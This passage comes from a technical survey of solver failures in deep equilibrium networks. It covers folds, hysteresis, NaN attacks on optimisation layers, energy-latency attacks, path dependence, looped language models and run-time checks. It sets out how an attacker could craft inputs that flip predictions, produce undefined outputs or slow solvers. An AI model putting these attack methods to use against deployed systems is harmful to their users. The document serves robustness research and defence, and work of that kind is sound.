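A DEQ that processes successive video frames might start each solve from the previous equilibrium. The state can then depend on past values of x, which is called hysteresis. If x rises slowly from −1, the state stays on the lower branch until x = 0.533 and then jumps up. If x then falls, the state stays on the upper branch until x = −0.533. At x = 0.3, for example, the state is −0.908 on the way up and 0.978 on the way down.

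The problem also occurs in mechanics. *Neural Control* (2026) deals with systems that have several stable equilibria for the same control setting, where a solver started from the last solution follows one branch. According to *Self-Consistent Neural Control* (2026), a structure's tangent stiffness, the counterpart of K, can become singular near critical equilibria, and a method that follows the equilibrium may switch branches there.

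A DEQ solver that always starts from zero has no such memory, but its output can still jump. In the example, plain iteration from zero reaches the upper equilibrium for every positive x and the lower one for every negative x, so the state jumps by 1.92 at x = 0, far from either fold. On both sides of the jump, K is 0.83 and the slope is only 0.10, so an attacker who looked for a small singular value at the returned equilibrium would miss the jump.

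The starting state lies in a different basin of attraction on each side of x = 0. A basin of attraction is the set of starting states from which the solver reaches a particular equilibrium. *On the difficulty of training Recurrent Neural Networks* (2012) uses a one-unit recurrent network, whose bias plays the role of x, to distinguish crossing a basin boundary from crossing a bifurcation, a point where equilibria appear, disappear or change stability. Crossing a basin boundary is enough to make gradients explode, even without a bifurcation. Crossing a bifurcation isn't always enough, because the network may be in a basin that the bifurcation doesn't affect.

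Folds still matter when the solver starts from zero, because they account for the extra equilibria. In a smooth layer with bounded output, such as a tanh layer, the number of equilibria can change as the input varies continuously only at a singular point. So if such a layer has exactly one equilibrium at some input and no singular points, it has exactly one at every input.

### What an attacker could gain

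The least an attacker gains from a fold is extra movement of the state along one branch. If the input starts 0.01 from the fold and the attacker moves it up to the fold, the state shifts by 5.5 times the input change. Moving the input slightly past the fold switches the state to another branch, for a total shift of 1.75 from an input change of just over 0.01. In both cases, the predicted class changes only if the readout responds to the difference between the original and final states.

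An undefined result is harder to obtain. By Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, a continuous layer whose outputs stay in a fixed box always has at least one equilibrium in that box. A fold in a tanh DEQ can therefore remove the equilibrium in use but never all of them. ReLU outputs are unbounded, so a ReLU DEQ may have no equilibrium. The earlier example z = max(0, 2z + x) has none for positive x. With x = 0.01, plain iteration from zero reaches 10,486 after 20 evaluations, and without a cap it would eventually overflow.

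Just past a fold, a solver can also return a state that meets its tolerance but is not an equilibrium. In the tanh example, when x exceeds 0.533 by a small amount δ, no equilibrium remains on the lower side, but the smallest residual there is only δ/2, near z = −0.707. A solver with a relative tolerance of 0.01 that approaches from below can therefore stop near −0.71 for inputs up to about 0.014 past the fold, although the only true equilibrium is 0.99. A stricter tolerance narrows this range, but plain iteration then needs a number of steps proportional to 1/√δ to pass this region, so an attacker can slow the model down by choosing inputs just past the fold.

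### Why gradients near a fold mislead the attacker

The exact gradient contains K⁻¹, so a small error in the state can cause a large error in the gradient. At x = 0.532, which is 0.001 below the fold, the true state is −0.725 and the slope is 9.0. If the solver returns −0.715, the formula gives 21.8. If it returns −0.705, the formula gives −85, which has the wrong sign. Both states have residuals below 0.001, so a tolerance of 0.01 would accept them. *Equilibrium Reasoners* (2026) describes the same effect in networks that solve reasoning problems by iteration, where a poorly conditioned inverse amplifies the effect of forward-solve errors on the gradient.

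The unrolled gradient errs in the opposite direction, underestimating the true gradient most where J is close to 1. Unrolling five undamped steps at the true state gives a gradient of 2.1 instead of 9.0, which has the right sign but gives the attack little indication that a jump is near.

With many inputs, the term (Cv)(uᵀB)/σ for the smallest singular value σ of K dominates the exact gradient near a fold, so the loss gradient points almost exactly along uᵀB or against it. One direction leads across the fold and the other away from it.

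PGD moves toward or away from the fold depending on whether the small movement of the state just before the fold raises the loss. That movement contains no information about the state after the jump, so PGD can move away from a fold even when crossing it would have changed the prediction. From further away, PGD may not detect the fold at all. At a distance of 0.1, the local formula predicts that an input change of 0.1 will move the state by 0.06, but a slightly larger change moves it by 1.84.

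Equilibria can merge at a kink in the activation without any warning in the gradient. In the ReLU example above, ‖K⁻¹‖ stays at 1 until they merge. *Bifurcations and loss jumps in RNN training* (2023) proves for piecewise-linear recurrent networks that one type of bifurcation makes the training gradient infinite and another makes it vanish. The theorems concern changes in the network's parameters, but these include the bias, which enters the equation much as an input does.

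### The closest demonstrated attack

*Beyond NaN* (Wong, Kinsey and colleagues, 2022) attacked networks that end in an optimisation layer. This layer outputs the solution to an optimisation problem whose coefficients come from the layers before it. In the experiments, the problem includes equality constraints Ay = b, where y is the solution and the network computes the matrix A from its input. If A loses rank, the solver divides by zero and returns NaN, the code for an undefined number.

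The attacker knows all the weights and may submit any valid input, such as an image whose pixel values lie between 0 and 1. The aim is to make the system fail, so the input need not resemble a real one. A standard result guides the search: the distance from A to the nearest singular matrix, in the spectral norm, equals its smallest singular value. Wong and colleagues tried three methods, each based on gradient descent over the input:

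- AllZeroRowCol sets one row or column of the current A to zero and searches for an input that makes the network output the resulting matrix.
- ZeroSingularValue sets the smallest singular value of A to zero, rebuilds the matrix and uses that as the target.
- ConditionGrad has no target matrix. It directly increases the logarithm of the condition number, the ratio of the largest singular value to the smallest.

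They tested the methods on three tasks. The first is sorting random vectors of 500 numbers into 50 bins. The second is solving Jigsaw Sudoku, a 4 × 4 puzzle with irregular coloured regions, from an image, so the network must read the constraints as well as the digits. The third is setting a car's acceleration and target speed from a picture of a traffic sign and the car's state. In this task, the attacker could change only the picture. The table gives the percentage of attacks that produced NaN.

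| Task | AllZeroRowCol | ZeroSingularValue | ConditionGrad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bins, 40 × 50 matrix | 100 | 0.67 | 85.33 |
| Bins, 50 × 50 matrix | 98 | 0 | 0 |
| Jigsaw Sudoku | 100 | 6.67 | 53.33 |
| Speed planning | 100 | 0 | 0 |

The crudest method worked best. Rounding errors left the matrix rebuilt by ZeroSingularValue slightly non-singular, even though the method targets the nearest singular matrix, which should be the easiest to reach. ConditionGrad often stalled at a condition number that was high but that the solver could still handle. An ordinary attack that tried to maximize the layer's output never produced NaN on the Sudoku task, where the condition number levelled off at about 1,000.

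Most of these results allow changes of any size. With some manual tuning, Wong and colleagues also found failing inputs within 0.2 per pixel of a Sudoku image and within 0.32 per pixel of a traffic-sign image, on a scale from 0 to 1. Those limits are about 6 and 10 times the usual limit of 8/255.

Their defence computes the singular value decomposition of A before the solver runs and raises every singular value below σ_max/β to that level, where β is a chosen bound on the condition number. The printed pseudocode contradicts the text by taking a minimum, which would cap the large values instead of raising the small ones. Every attack failed with β at 2, 10, 100 or 200. The decomposition takes less computation than the optimisation.

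The effect on accuracy depends on β. On Jigsaw Sudoku, average accuracy rose from 91% to between 93% and 96%. In the 50 × 50 bin task, the test loss fell from 4.43 to 3.93 with β = 200 but rose to 11.53 with β = 10. Wong and colleagues conclude that tuning β avoids any loss of performance. Their results support this only if one can choose β separately for each task.

The defence guarantees an output, but not a correct one. The relative error of the solution can be as large as the original condition number divided by β, and this ratio grows without limit as A approaches singularity. The paper suggests passing this error estimate to whatever system uses the output. That seems essential for a car, since a finite but wrong speed is harder to detect than NaN.

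Software can hide the failure even without a defence. Wong and colleagues found that a common linear solver in PyTorch and TensorFlow returned badly wrong numbers for singular matrices. The optimisation library qpth also returned values without warning for problems with contradictory inequality constraints. In one version of the speed-planning experiment, the layer broke its explicit constraints in 38.6% of cases.

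### What carries over to a DEQ

An attacker with full access to a DEQ can also search for inputs that make K singular. The attacker would naturally try to reduce the smallest singular value of K. When that value is positive and not repeated, its derivative is uᵀ(dK)v, where u and v are the corresponding left and right singular vectors. ConditionGrad is the closest precedent for this search. K is usually too large for a full decomposition, so the attacker would have to estimate the smallest singular value from products of K and Kᵀ with vectors.

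AllZeroRowCol, the method that worked best, has no general counterpart for tanh DEQs. The earlier layers of Wong and colleagues' networks can change every entry of A, but in a tanh DEQ the matrix K = I − diag(1 − z*²)W varies only through the state. A row of K can be zero only if every off-diagonal entry in that row of W is already zero, which is almost never true of a trained weight matrix.

In the tanh example, K is about 1.68√d near the fold, so it falls faster and faster as x approaches 0.533. A step of finite size is therefore also likely to overshoot, and the state then jumps to the upper branch, where K is 0.95. Tracking jumps in the state would work better than waiting for a singular K, because an attacker who waited would see K become well conditioned again and might discard a successful attack.

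A singular A stops the optimisation layer from producing an answer, but a singular K need not stop a DEQ, because neither plain iteration nor Anderson acceleration inverts K. Newton's method does invert K and can take a very long step near a fold. The backward solve always depends on K⁻¹, so undefined values are more likely to appear in training or in the attacker's gradient than in the prediction.

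The defences also differ. Wong and colleagues can repair A before the solver uses it, but K is evaluated at the equilibrium, so it is available only after the solve. Raising K's small singular values in the backward pass would limit the training gradient but would not move the equilibria or their folds. When Wong and colleagues limited the largest singular value of A in the optimisation layer, AllZeroRowCol still broke every model, since the smallest singular value could still reach zero. A similar limit on J can protect a DEQ. Because K = I − J, keeping ‖J‖₂ ≤ κ < 1 forces the smallest singular value of K to be at least 1 − κ.

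No published attack appears to target the singularity of K in a trained DEQ. Yang and colleagues attacked trained DEQs through the gradient of the loss. *Unveiling and Mitigating Adversarial Vulnerabilities in Iterative Optimizers* (2025) extends ordinary gradient attacks to iterative optimisation methods. These attacks require only a differentiable output that some small perturbation can change noticeably. The evidence for the threat described here therefore comes from theory and from attacks on related layers. How often a trained DEQ has a fold within 8/255 of a test image is unknown.

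Yang and colleagues observed that an adversarially trained DEQ needs more solver steps to reach an equilibrium, or fails to reach one. A nearly singular K would slow plain iteration, but so would an eigenvalue of J near −1, which can occur while K is far from singular. Slow convergence alone therefore doesn't show that K is nearly singular.

### Following a chosen branch through a fold

If an input has several equilibria, a model needs a rule for choosing one to make its output a function of the input. In a September 2026 preprint, Borisevich proposes choosing by continuation, which starts from a known equilibrium at a known input and follows the branch as the input moves along a given path. The basic method, described in the previous section, requires K to be invertible along the whole path. An extension can pass through simple folds.

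The extension treats both the state and the position s along the input path as unknowns, so the solutions form a curve in one more dimension. The matrix K describes how the equation changes with the state. Adding a column for how the equation changes with s gives an n × (n + 1) matrix, which keeps full row rank at a simple fold. Adding the curve's unit tangent vector as a row makes the matrix square and invertible. If σ is the smallest singular value of the n × (n + 1) matrix, the inverse of the square matrix has norm at most max(1, 1/σ).

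The solver can then take a short step along the curve, correct it with Newton's method, and repeat. At a fold the curve continues smoothly while the input reverses direction. For the tanh example with w = 2, using z to measure progress along the curve gives the matrix [[0, −1/2], [1, 0]] at the fold. Its inverse has norm 2, although K is zero.

Numerical analysts have long used this technique, as Borisevich acknowledges. The new claim is that, for equilibrium networks, the work needed to find the selected equilibrium to b binary digits grows at most polynomially with b and the size of the problem. This guarantee requires a verified starting equilibrium, a direction of travel, a positive lower bound on σ, and known limits on the length of the curve and on the second derivatives near it. The end point must lie in a bracket that isolates the desired crossing of the target input, and the input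 must still be changing at at least a minimum rate there. If any check fails or the computing budget runs out, the method reports an inconclusive result.

These conditions exclude a target that is a fold and any point where the wide matrix also loses rank. The automatic construction of local certificates needs a smooth activation, so it doesn't cover ReLU. It also doesn't find the starting equilibrium or prove that the curve is short enough, and both could be difficult for a large trained network.

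Borisevich tested the idea on the tanh example. The run started at z = −0.8 and x = 0.501, passed both folds and ended at x = −0.51 with z = 0.788. A second solver started from the same point and moved x steadily to −0.51, beginning each solve from its previous state, and reached z = −0.986. Both answers satisfy the equation almost exactly, but they differ by 1.77. A small residual therefore shows that a state is an equilibrium, but not that it is the intended one.

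The successful run covered the curve in 35 local stretches. With this example's constants, the proof's step size would allow for about 14,000, which suggests the guarantee is very cautious. The run used ordinary floating-point arithmetic and a single state variable, so it illustrates the mechanism but is not a certified computation. Borisevich checked the core of the fold theorem with Lean 4, a program that verifies formal proofs. The theorem that assembles local certificates into a full path has only a written proof.

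Following a branch through a fold doesn't make the prediction robust, even with a certificate. For example, a path that starts on the lower branch at x = 0.5, where z = −0.80, and targets x = 0.6 runs up to x = 0.533, back to x = −0.533, and then forward along the upper branch to z = 0.99. An input change of 0.1 still moves the output state by 1.79. The method makes the choice of equilibrium explicit and repeatable, but preventing the jump requires a model with no fold within its permitted inputs.

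## What the output means when the solver fails

An ordinary network always completes its computation, but a DEQ's solver can stop without reaching an equilibrium. The readout still converts the returned state into class scores that look like any others. How wrong those scores are depends on why the solver stopped.

### Five kinds of failure

A state that is a single number is enough to show each failure. The solver in this table is plain iteration, starting from zero unless the table gives another starting point.

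| Failure | Layer f(z) | Returned state | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| No equilibrium exists | z + 1 | 20 after 20 evaluations | none |
| The iteration cycles | tanh(−1.5z + 0.01) | −0.856 after 20 evaluations, 0.860 after 21 | 0.004 |
| Convergence is too slow | 0.99z + 0.01 | 0.18 after 20 evaluations | 1 |
| The result depends on the start | tanh(2z + 0.3) | 0.978 from 0, −0.908 from −1 | both |
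| The solver returns its start | 0.999z + 0.001 | 0.5 from 0.5, with a tolerance of 0.01 | 1 |

With f(z) = z + 1, the residual stays at 1, so a test of its absolute size never passes. But the residual relative to the size of f shrinks as f grows. It falls below 0.01 after about 100 evaluations, and the solver then reports convergence even though no equilibrium exists. In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026) found similar false convergence in randomly initialised transformers that received the input only at the start. In one design the state grew without limit, so each step changed its direction less and less, and a measure based on direction alone suggested convergence.

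In the cycling example, the state eventually alternates between about −0.86 and 0.86, on either side of the equilibrium. If the readout assigns positive states to one class and negative states to another, the prediction depends on whether the iteration cap is odd or even.

The layer tanh(2z + 0.3) has two stable equilibria because its input lies between two folds. The residual is zero at both, so it can't be used to choose between them.

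### Divergence and ill-conditioning

A problem is ill-conditioned when K⁻¹ is large, which depends on the equilibrium, whereas divergence also depends on the solver. In the cycling example, J is −1.5 and K is 2.5, so the problem is well conditioned even though plain iteration fails. With the damping of one half used earlier, five evaluations reduce a small error about a thousandfold.

With damping factor τ, an eigenvalue λ of J becomes 1 − τ(1 − λ). Its magnitude is below 1 when

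τ < 2(1 − Re λ)/|1 − λ|²

For λ = −1.5 the limit on τ is 0.8. More generally, some positive τ gives local convergence whenever every eigenvalue has real part below 1. *Fixed-Point Reasoners* (Movahedi, Milovanović and colleagues, 2026) presents this theorem as a classical result and builds a solver on it. The solver multiplies τ by a constant below 1 whenever the residual has not improved for a set number of steps.

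The required damping can be impractically strong. Take

J = [[0.9, −2], [2, 0.9]]

whose eigenvalues are 0.9 ± 2i. Here τ must be below 0.05, and even the best choice needs about 5,500 evaluations to reduce the error a thousandfold. Yet both singular values of K are 2.0, so the problem is as well conditioned as a problem can be, and Newton's method would solve a linear layer with this J in one step. If an eigenvalue is real and above 1, damping doesn't help at all. At the middle equilibrium of z = tanh(2z), J is 2 and the damped factor is 1 + τ.

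The layer 0.99z + 0.01 has the opposite problem. Plain iteration converges from any starting point, but K is 0.01, so changing the constant term by 1 moves the equilibrium by 100.

### Residual and error

A solver can measure its residual but not its distance from the solution. To relate the two, let z be the returned state and r = f(z, x) − z. The equilibrium has zero residual, so subtracting its equation gives

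r = K̄(z* − z)

where K̄ is the average of K along the line from z to z*. If K̄ has an inverse,

‖z* − z‖ ≤ ‖K̄⁻¹‖ ‖r‖

and for a contraction with factor κ the right-hand side is at most ‖r‖/(1 − κ).

A residual of 0.001 means an error of about 0.1 when 1 − J = 0.01, but only 0.0004 when J = −1.5. So even if a solver has trouble converging, a small residual can more reliably indicate a small error once it does converge.

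Dividing the residual by the size of f doesn't remove the problem. For f(z) = 0.99z + 0.01, whose solution is z = 1, a solver started from zero with a relative tolerance of 0.01 stops after about 70 evaluations and reports success at z = 0.50.

The last layer in the table is the extreme case. At z = 0.5 it returns 0.5005, a relative change of 0.001, so the solver accepts its starting point immediately. Any layer of the form z + εg(z, x) with a small ε behaves this way. Its equilibria are the zeros of g, but its residual is εg, so reducing ε makes every state look closer to an equilibrium without moving the equilibria.

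With more than one state variable, the error also depends on the direction of the residual. In the earlier two-dimensional example from Silva, K⁻¹ is [[10, 100], [0, 10]]. A residual of 0.001 in the first coordinate means an error of 0.01, while the same residual in the second coordinate means an error of about 0.1.

### How many evaluations convergence takes

If each evaluation multiplies the error by κ, a thousandfold reduction takes ln(1000)/(−ln κ) evaluations, rounded up. The table also gives the share of the initial error that remains at caps of 8 and 30 evaluations.

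| Contraction factor | Evaluations for a thousandfold reduction | Error left after 8 | Error left after 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10 | 0.4% | below 0.001% |
| 0.9 | 66 | 43% | 4% |
| 0.99 | 688 | 92% | 74% |
| 0.999 | 6,905 | 99% | 97% |

Anderson's and Broyden's methods can do much better than this, as they did in the running example. But the table shows why a cap that is more than enough for one model can be useless for another.

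The same holds for different inputs to one model. According to *Circular Predictive Coding Unlocks Effective Depth* (2026), the number of iterations depends on both the layer's contraction rate and the input's difficulty. In the running example, z = tanh(0.9z + x), each iteration near the equilibrium multiplies the error by 0.08 at x = 1 and by 0.89 at x = 0.01. Reducing the error a thousandfold takes 3 evaluations at x = 1 and 61 at x = 0.01.

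### What early stopping does to trained models

In the classic study of real networks, Bai and colleagues (2021) observed that equilibria become harder to find as training proceeds. By the end of training, a DEQ can need more than three times as many evaluations to meet the same tolerance, even in designs that guarantee convergence. On CIFAR-10 with a fixed cap, the final residuals of both the forward and the backward solve grew during training and then levelled off at a poor value. The norm of J also grew. Bai and colleagues suggest that training pushes the model to behave like an ever deeper network.

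Small design changes could turn this drift into failure. In a DEQ built from a transformer layer, the standard building block of language models, removing the normalisation at the end of the layer made the solver diverge after about 25,000 training steps. Removing weight normalisation, which separates the length of each weight vector from its direction, made it diverge after about 18,000.

Bai and colleagues also varied the number of evaluations for this language model. The results are perplexities on WikiText-103, where lower is better.

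| Evaluations in training | Evaluations in use | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 30 | 24.0 |
| 30 | 12 | 29.2 |
| 20 | 20 | 26.0 |
| 15 | none | training diverged |

An image classifier that processes several resolutions at once lost accuracy in the same way. It classified 93.6% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly with 17 evaluations and 89.1% with 6, so it made about 70% more errors with 6.

These losses are moderate because a state far from equilibrium can still contain most of the information that the readout needs. One version of the image classifier, trained with Jacobian regularisation (a penalty on the size of J), reached 85.8% accuracy after one evaluation and 93.1% after six. Good average accuracy is therefore weak evidence that a solver converged. The averages also come from ordinary test inputs, whereas an attacker can search for inputs on which early stopping does the most damage.

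### Dependence on the starting state

A model can converge to a very small residual and still give an output that depends on where the solver started. Anil, Pokle and colleagues (2022), in *Path Independent Equilibrium Models Can Better Exploit Test-Time Computation*, call a model path independent if, for a given input, it reaches the same limiting behaviour from every starting point, whether that is an equilibrium or a repeating cycle.

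The Asymptotic Alignment score measures how closely a model's results agree when the solver starts from different points. The solver runs on a batch of inputs from the usual start, often zero, then runs again with each input starting from another input's equilibrium. The score is the average cosine similarity between each input's two results, so a score of 1 means that the two results point in exactly the same direction for every input, though their lengths may differ.

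Anil and colleagues tested whether the score misses dependence on unusual starts by using an optimiser to search for starting states that would lead to a different result. The search could use any starting state, however far from zero. The two tasks were finding the path through a 13 × 13 maze and computing the parity of every prefix of a 64-bit string. The models had trained on 9 × 9 mazes and 32-bit strings.

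| Model and task | Score | Accuracy | Score after attack | Accuracy after attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path dependent, mazes | 0.32 | 87.12% | 0.09 | 0% |
| Path independent, mazes | 1.00 | 100% | 1.00 | 100% |
| Path dependent, parity | 0.62 | 66.66% | 0.18 | 0% |
| Path independent, parity | 0.99 | 100% | 0.99 | 100% |

An attacker who can't control the starting state can still exploit path dependence, because changing the input can put the same starting state in a different basin of attraction. This caused the jump at x = 0 in the earlier example.

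Across many trained networks, the score correlated strongly with accuracy when the models ran for enough iterations. Path-independent models kept improving with further iterations on harder problems, whereas path-dependent models often got worse beyond the number used in training. To test for causation, Anil and colleagues retrained 12 parity networks. Starting half of each batch from random noise, or randomly varying the number of iterations, raised both the score and accuracy. Penalizing agreement between results from different starts lowered both. Random starts could also help for other reasons, as training noise often does, but the penalty's effect makes a causal link more plausible.

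Path independence doesn't require a small residual. One maze DEQ, trained with the unrolled gradient, had an average residual norm of 11.83 on 9 × 9 mazes, but its path independence score was 0.96 and its accuracy was 99.96%. Another network settled into different cycles under plain iteration and Broyden's method, yet solved 99.98% of mazes with the first and 99.97% with the second. In these models, the readout evidently didn't depend on the part of the state that kept changing.

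Nor does path independence limit sensitivity to the input, as the earlier bound for contractions showed.

### When the solver returns its start

Some DEQs use a separate network to compute a good starting state from the input, which can make the solver redundant. Singh (2026) studied such a model in *The Equilibrium Is the Initialization*. Its layer was based on the equations of a damped mechanical system. One task was to decide whether a statement follows from given premises (the ProofWriter dataset), and the other was to decide whether one node of a small graph is reachable from another within a given number of steps.

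The main measurement was a substitution test, which passes the starting state straight to the readout and skips the solver. On the graph task, this left accuracy unchanged in all 18 runs that used a solver. In the original design, the solver had moved the state by less than a millionth on average. On ProofWriter, accuracy didn't change in three of five runs and changed by 0.32 points in a fourth. (The abstract reports no change in 18 of 19 runs, but the tables list 23.)

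The fifth ProofWriter run diverged. The state it returned was an average distance of 171 from the starting point, and accuracy was 81.77%. Replacing that state with zeros raised accuracy to 83.23%, so the solver was adding noise.

The problem was not visible in the solver's iteration counts. On the graph task, 99.9% of solves ran to the cap of 300 iterations, although the state barely moved. The correlation between the iteration count and the true distance between the nodes was only 0.009, so the long solves did not reflect harder problems.

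A more common test, which replaces the solved state with zeros, was also misleading because it removes the information already in the starting state along with the solver's contribution. On ProofWriter, it lowered accuracy by 0 to 44 points, depending on the run.

Singh first suspected a term in the layer that pulls the state back towards its start, but removing it changed nothing. When Singh retrained the model from noisy starts, the solver returned the noisy starts and the readout learned to ignore them. Singh settles on the explanation that training did not push the solver to be useful, because the readout could solve both tasks from other inputs that it received directly. A plain two-layer network did about as well. The layer also began training close to the identity, with a step size of 0.05, in the z + εg form that makes residuals small everywhere.

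The evidence covers one family of architectures and two small tasks. On the graph task, the implementation passed no gradient to the network that produced the solver's starting state, so that network stayed at its random initial weights. The study shows that this failure can happen, but not how common it is. When it happens, the sensitivity matrix K⁻¹B gives no information about robustness, because the returned state depends on x only through the starting network.

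### Attacks on running time

A solver that stops when it meets a tolerance takes longer on some inputs than on others, so an attacker can try to increase delay or energy use instead of causing a wrong answer. The survey *Energy-Latency Attacks* (2025) covers these attacks on networks whose computation varies with the input, such as those that can answer at an early layer.

Neural ODEs are closely related to DEQs. A neural ODE computes its state by solving a differential equation, and an adaptive solver chooses each step size from an estimate of the local error. *Efficient Certified Training and Robustness Verification of Neural ODEs* (2023) describes an attack that uses PGD to push the error estimates of the first two steps across the nearest threshold at which the solver would select a different step size. The attack succeeds as soon as the sequence of steps changes. It isn't specifically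 designed to increase the number of steps, but it shows that small input changes can control which steps a solver takes.

The natural objective for an attack on a DEQ would be the residual after a fixed number of evaluations, which the attacker can increase with PGD by differentiating through the solver's steps. In the running example, moving x from 0.1 to 0.001 raises the factor by which each evaluation multiplies the error near the equilibrium from 0.67 to 0.90, so reducing the error a thousandfold takes 66 evaluations instead of 18. Inputs just past a fold can take even longer.

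The iteration cap limits how much an attack can delay the solver. If a typical image needs 6 evaluations and the cap is 30, the attack can multiply the solver's work by at most five. But the cap also stops slow solves before they converge, so the attack may cause a wrong prediction instead of further delay.

Processing inputs in batches can spread the delay to other users. In the implementation by Movahedi and colleagues, inputs that have converged stay in the batch until the slowest one finishes. An attacker might not need a perturbation, since the model in that work is designed to spend more iterations on harder Sudoku puzzles. Finding out how much a perturbation of 8/255 would lengthen the solve of a trained image DEQ requires a direct measurement.

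### How often looped language models reach fixed points

A looped language model applies the same block of transformer layers several times before it predicts the next token. This is plain iteration on a DEQ's equation, usually for a fixed number of loops and without a convergence test. Recent studies of these models therefore show how often current networks reach an equilibrium when convergence is not enforced.

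Blayney and colleagues ran four models for 128 loops on 256 school-level mathematics questions and measured how far each earlier state was from the final one. Three models (Huginn-0125, a version of Llama adapted for looping, and Parcae) approached a fixed point within a few loops. The fourth, Ouro, kept drifting. In the models that converged, a small minority of tokens behaved differently.

The design of the loop explains part of the difference. Huginn, the adapted Llama and Parcae feed the original input into every loop, but Ouro doesn't. Blayney and colleagues tested randomly initialised 12-layer models and found that no design was stable without this repeated input. Most designs were stable with it, but Ouro's arrangement of normalisation layers remained unstable.

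*Stability and Generalization in Looped Transformers* (Labovich, 2026) gives a further reason to repeat the input. Without this repetition, a smooth looped network has only isolated fixed points for almost every setting of its weights, and these points are the same for all inputs. The input can then affect the limit only by determining which basin of attraction the iteration starts in. In Labovich's experiments on Sudoku, one design that repeated the input but didn't normalise the output of each loop never reached a fixed point.

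With such normalisation, every converged state that Labovich examined had a spectral radius below 1. This finding adds limited information, because plain iteration hardly ever settles at a fixed point with a radius above 1. Labovich also notes that the result is local, so it doesn't establish the size of the basin of attraction or guarantee that the usual starting point lies inside it.

Training also affects how well a model tolerates extra loops. In *Towards Looped Models Done Right*, Huang, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained a model for exactly five loops with backpropagation through all of them. Running it for 64 loops raised perplexity by more than 25%. When they backpropagated through only the last two loops, the increase was at most 2%. They describe the field as divided between groups that keep a small, fixed number of loops and groups that train for fixed points.

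Their own work shows why the difference matters in practice. For each token, a language model stores vectors called keys and values, which it uses to process later tokens. Near a fixed point, these vectors hardly change from loop to loop, so the model can save memory by keeping only the last set. In a model with 1.6 billion parameters trained at a fixed depth, this shortcut reduced accuracy on the mathematics questions from 50.6% to 21.2% because the model hadn't reached an equilibrium.

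Even in Huginn, tokens converge after different numbers of loops, and the number is only weakly correlated with a token's position in the text (0.14). Huang and colleagues count a token as converged once its state changes by less than 2% per loop for the rest of the run. This criterion is loose. By the arithmetic above, if the error shrinks by a factor of 0.9 per loop, a state that last changed by 2% can still be up to 18% away from the fixed point.

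Convergence is common in current looped models but not guaranteed, and it depends on choices that developers often make for other reasons. Blayney and colleagues tested models on ordinary questions, so their measurements don't show whether an attacker could find inputs on which the same models fail to converge.

### Checks at run time

A deployed DEQ can detect many of these failures while it runs. The check that needs the least computation is to record each input's residual at the state the readout will use. A single residual for the whole batch can hide a failure. In a batch of 100 inputs with outputs of similar size, if 99 are solved exactly and one has a relative residual of 0.09, the batch's relative residual is 0.009, which passes a tolerance of 0.01. The system should also record the size of the state, which exposes cases like z + 1, where the relative residual becomes small only because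 its denominator grows.

Under plain iteration, two successive residuals also give a rough estimate of the error without further evaluations. After ten evaluations of the running example at x = 0.01, the residual is 0.00341, which is 0.896 times the previous one. If the error keeps shrinking at that rate, the remaining distance to the fixed point is 0.00341/(1 − 0.896) = 0.033, close to the true distance of 0.032. The estimate is less reliable when several eigenvalues have similar magnitudes.

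A second solve from a different start can reveal path dependence. In the earlier example z = tanh(2z + x), starts at 0 and −1 disagree for small positive x, which indicates the jump at x = 0 that K doesn't reveal. The check also detects a solver that returns its starting point unchanged. Anil and colleagues found that on the parity task, agreement between starts was higher for correct predictions than for wrong ones, so low agreement can flag possible errors without labels. The comparison should cover the states' lengths and the resulting class scores as well as the states' directions. Agreement between two starts doesn't prove the equilibrium is unique, and each extra start requires another solve.

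If the solver starts from a learned state, developers can also run Singh's substitution test before deployment. If skipping the solver doesn't change accuracy, the other checks are monitoring a computation that the model doesn't need for its accuracy.

A conditioning estimate relates the residual r to the prediction. Let m be the predicted class's lead over a rival. Running the backward solve used for the gradient, with m in place of the loss, gives a vector u. The lead at the true equilibrium is approximately m + uᵀr, so the predicted class may change once the solver converges if uᵀr is negative and larger in size than m. The same vector gives the sensitivity of the lead to the input, uᵀ∂f/∂x, so one extra solve is enough to estimate the effects of both the solver's error and a small perturbation. In the running example after ten evaluations, the estimate moves the state from 0.0648 to 0.0976,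 close to the true 0.0969. The estimate is a linear approximation, and the backward solve can fail when K is nearly singular, which is also a warning sign.

When a check fails, the system can first try stronger damping or another solver, and abstain from a prediction if that doesn't help. The thresholds need to be calibrated on ordinary inputs, because a strict limit on the residual would have rejected mazes that the DEQ with an average residual of 11.83 solved almost perfectly. Abstention also lets an attacker deny service with inputs that reliably fail the checks.

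The checks can detect a failed solve, but not an adversarial input that the model solves correctly. In the running example, changing x from 0.1 to −0.1 moves the state from 0.50 to −0.50, which can change the class. Because the layer is a contraction, both inputs pass every check: for each input, the solver converges, every start leads to the same state, and the equilibrium is not badly conditioned.

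## How the solver distorts measurements of robustness

A solver failure can mislead the people testing a model as well as those using it, because a wrong gradient can make PGD fail, and the model then looks robust. *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness* (2026) reports that many proposed defences for ordinary networks relied on gradient masking and later failed against stronger attacks. A DEQ can mask its gradients even when no one has designed a defence for it.

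### Two ways to get a useless gradient

The exact gradient is correct only at an equilibrium, so it can mislead an attacker when the solver stops elsewhere. For example, plain iteration cycles on the layer z = tanh(−1.5z + x), and at x = 0.01 the solver returns −0.856 after 20 evaluations. Suppose that negative states mean the correct class and that the attacker may change x by up to 0.02. At the returned state, the formula for the exact gradient gives a slope of 0.19, so the attacker raises x to 0.03. The state is still about −0.85, and the attack fails. Lowering x to −0.01 would have given +0.856, because the cycle then starts in the opposite phase, so an attacker who ignored the gradient and tried both directions would have succeeded.

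The gradient can also mislead when the solver converges perfectly, if the prediction uses a state from earlier in the solve. Take two state variables driven by the same input:

a = 0.9a + x and b = 5x

Suppose the correct class leads its rival by a − b plus a constant. At the equilibrium, a is 10x and b is 5x, so the lead grows by 5 per unit of x. After three evaluations from zero, b is already 5x but a is only 2.71x, so the lead shrinks by 2.29 per unit of x. If a model makes its prediction after three evaluations, an attacker who uses the equilibrium's gradient will decrease x, which increases the correct class's lead.

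### Higher accuracy under attack

Yang and colleagues found both problems in image classifiers. They trained DEQs of two sizes, DEQ-Large (10 million parameters) and DEQ-XL (48 million), on CIFAR-10 with adversarial training, using ten steps of PGD, a step size of 2/255 and a limit of 8/255 per pixel. Both sizes use Broyden's method for the forward and backward solves. For some models, they used the exact gradient to create the training attacks and update the weights, and for others they used the unrolled gradient.

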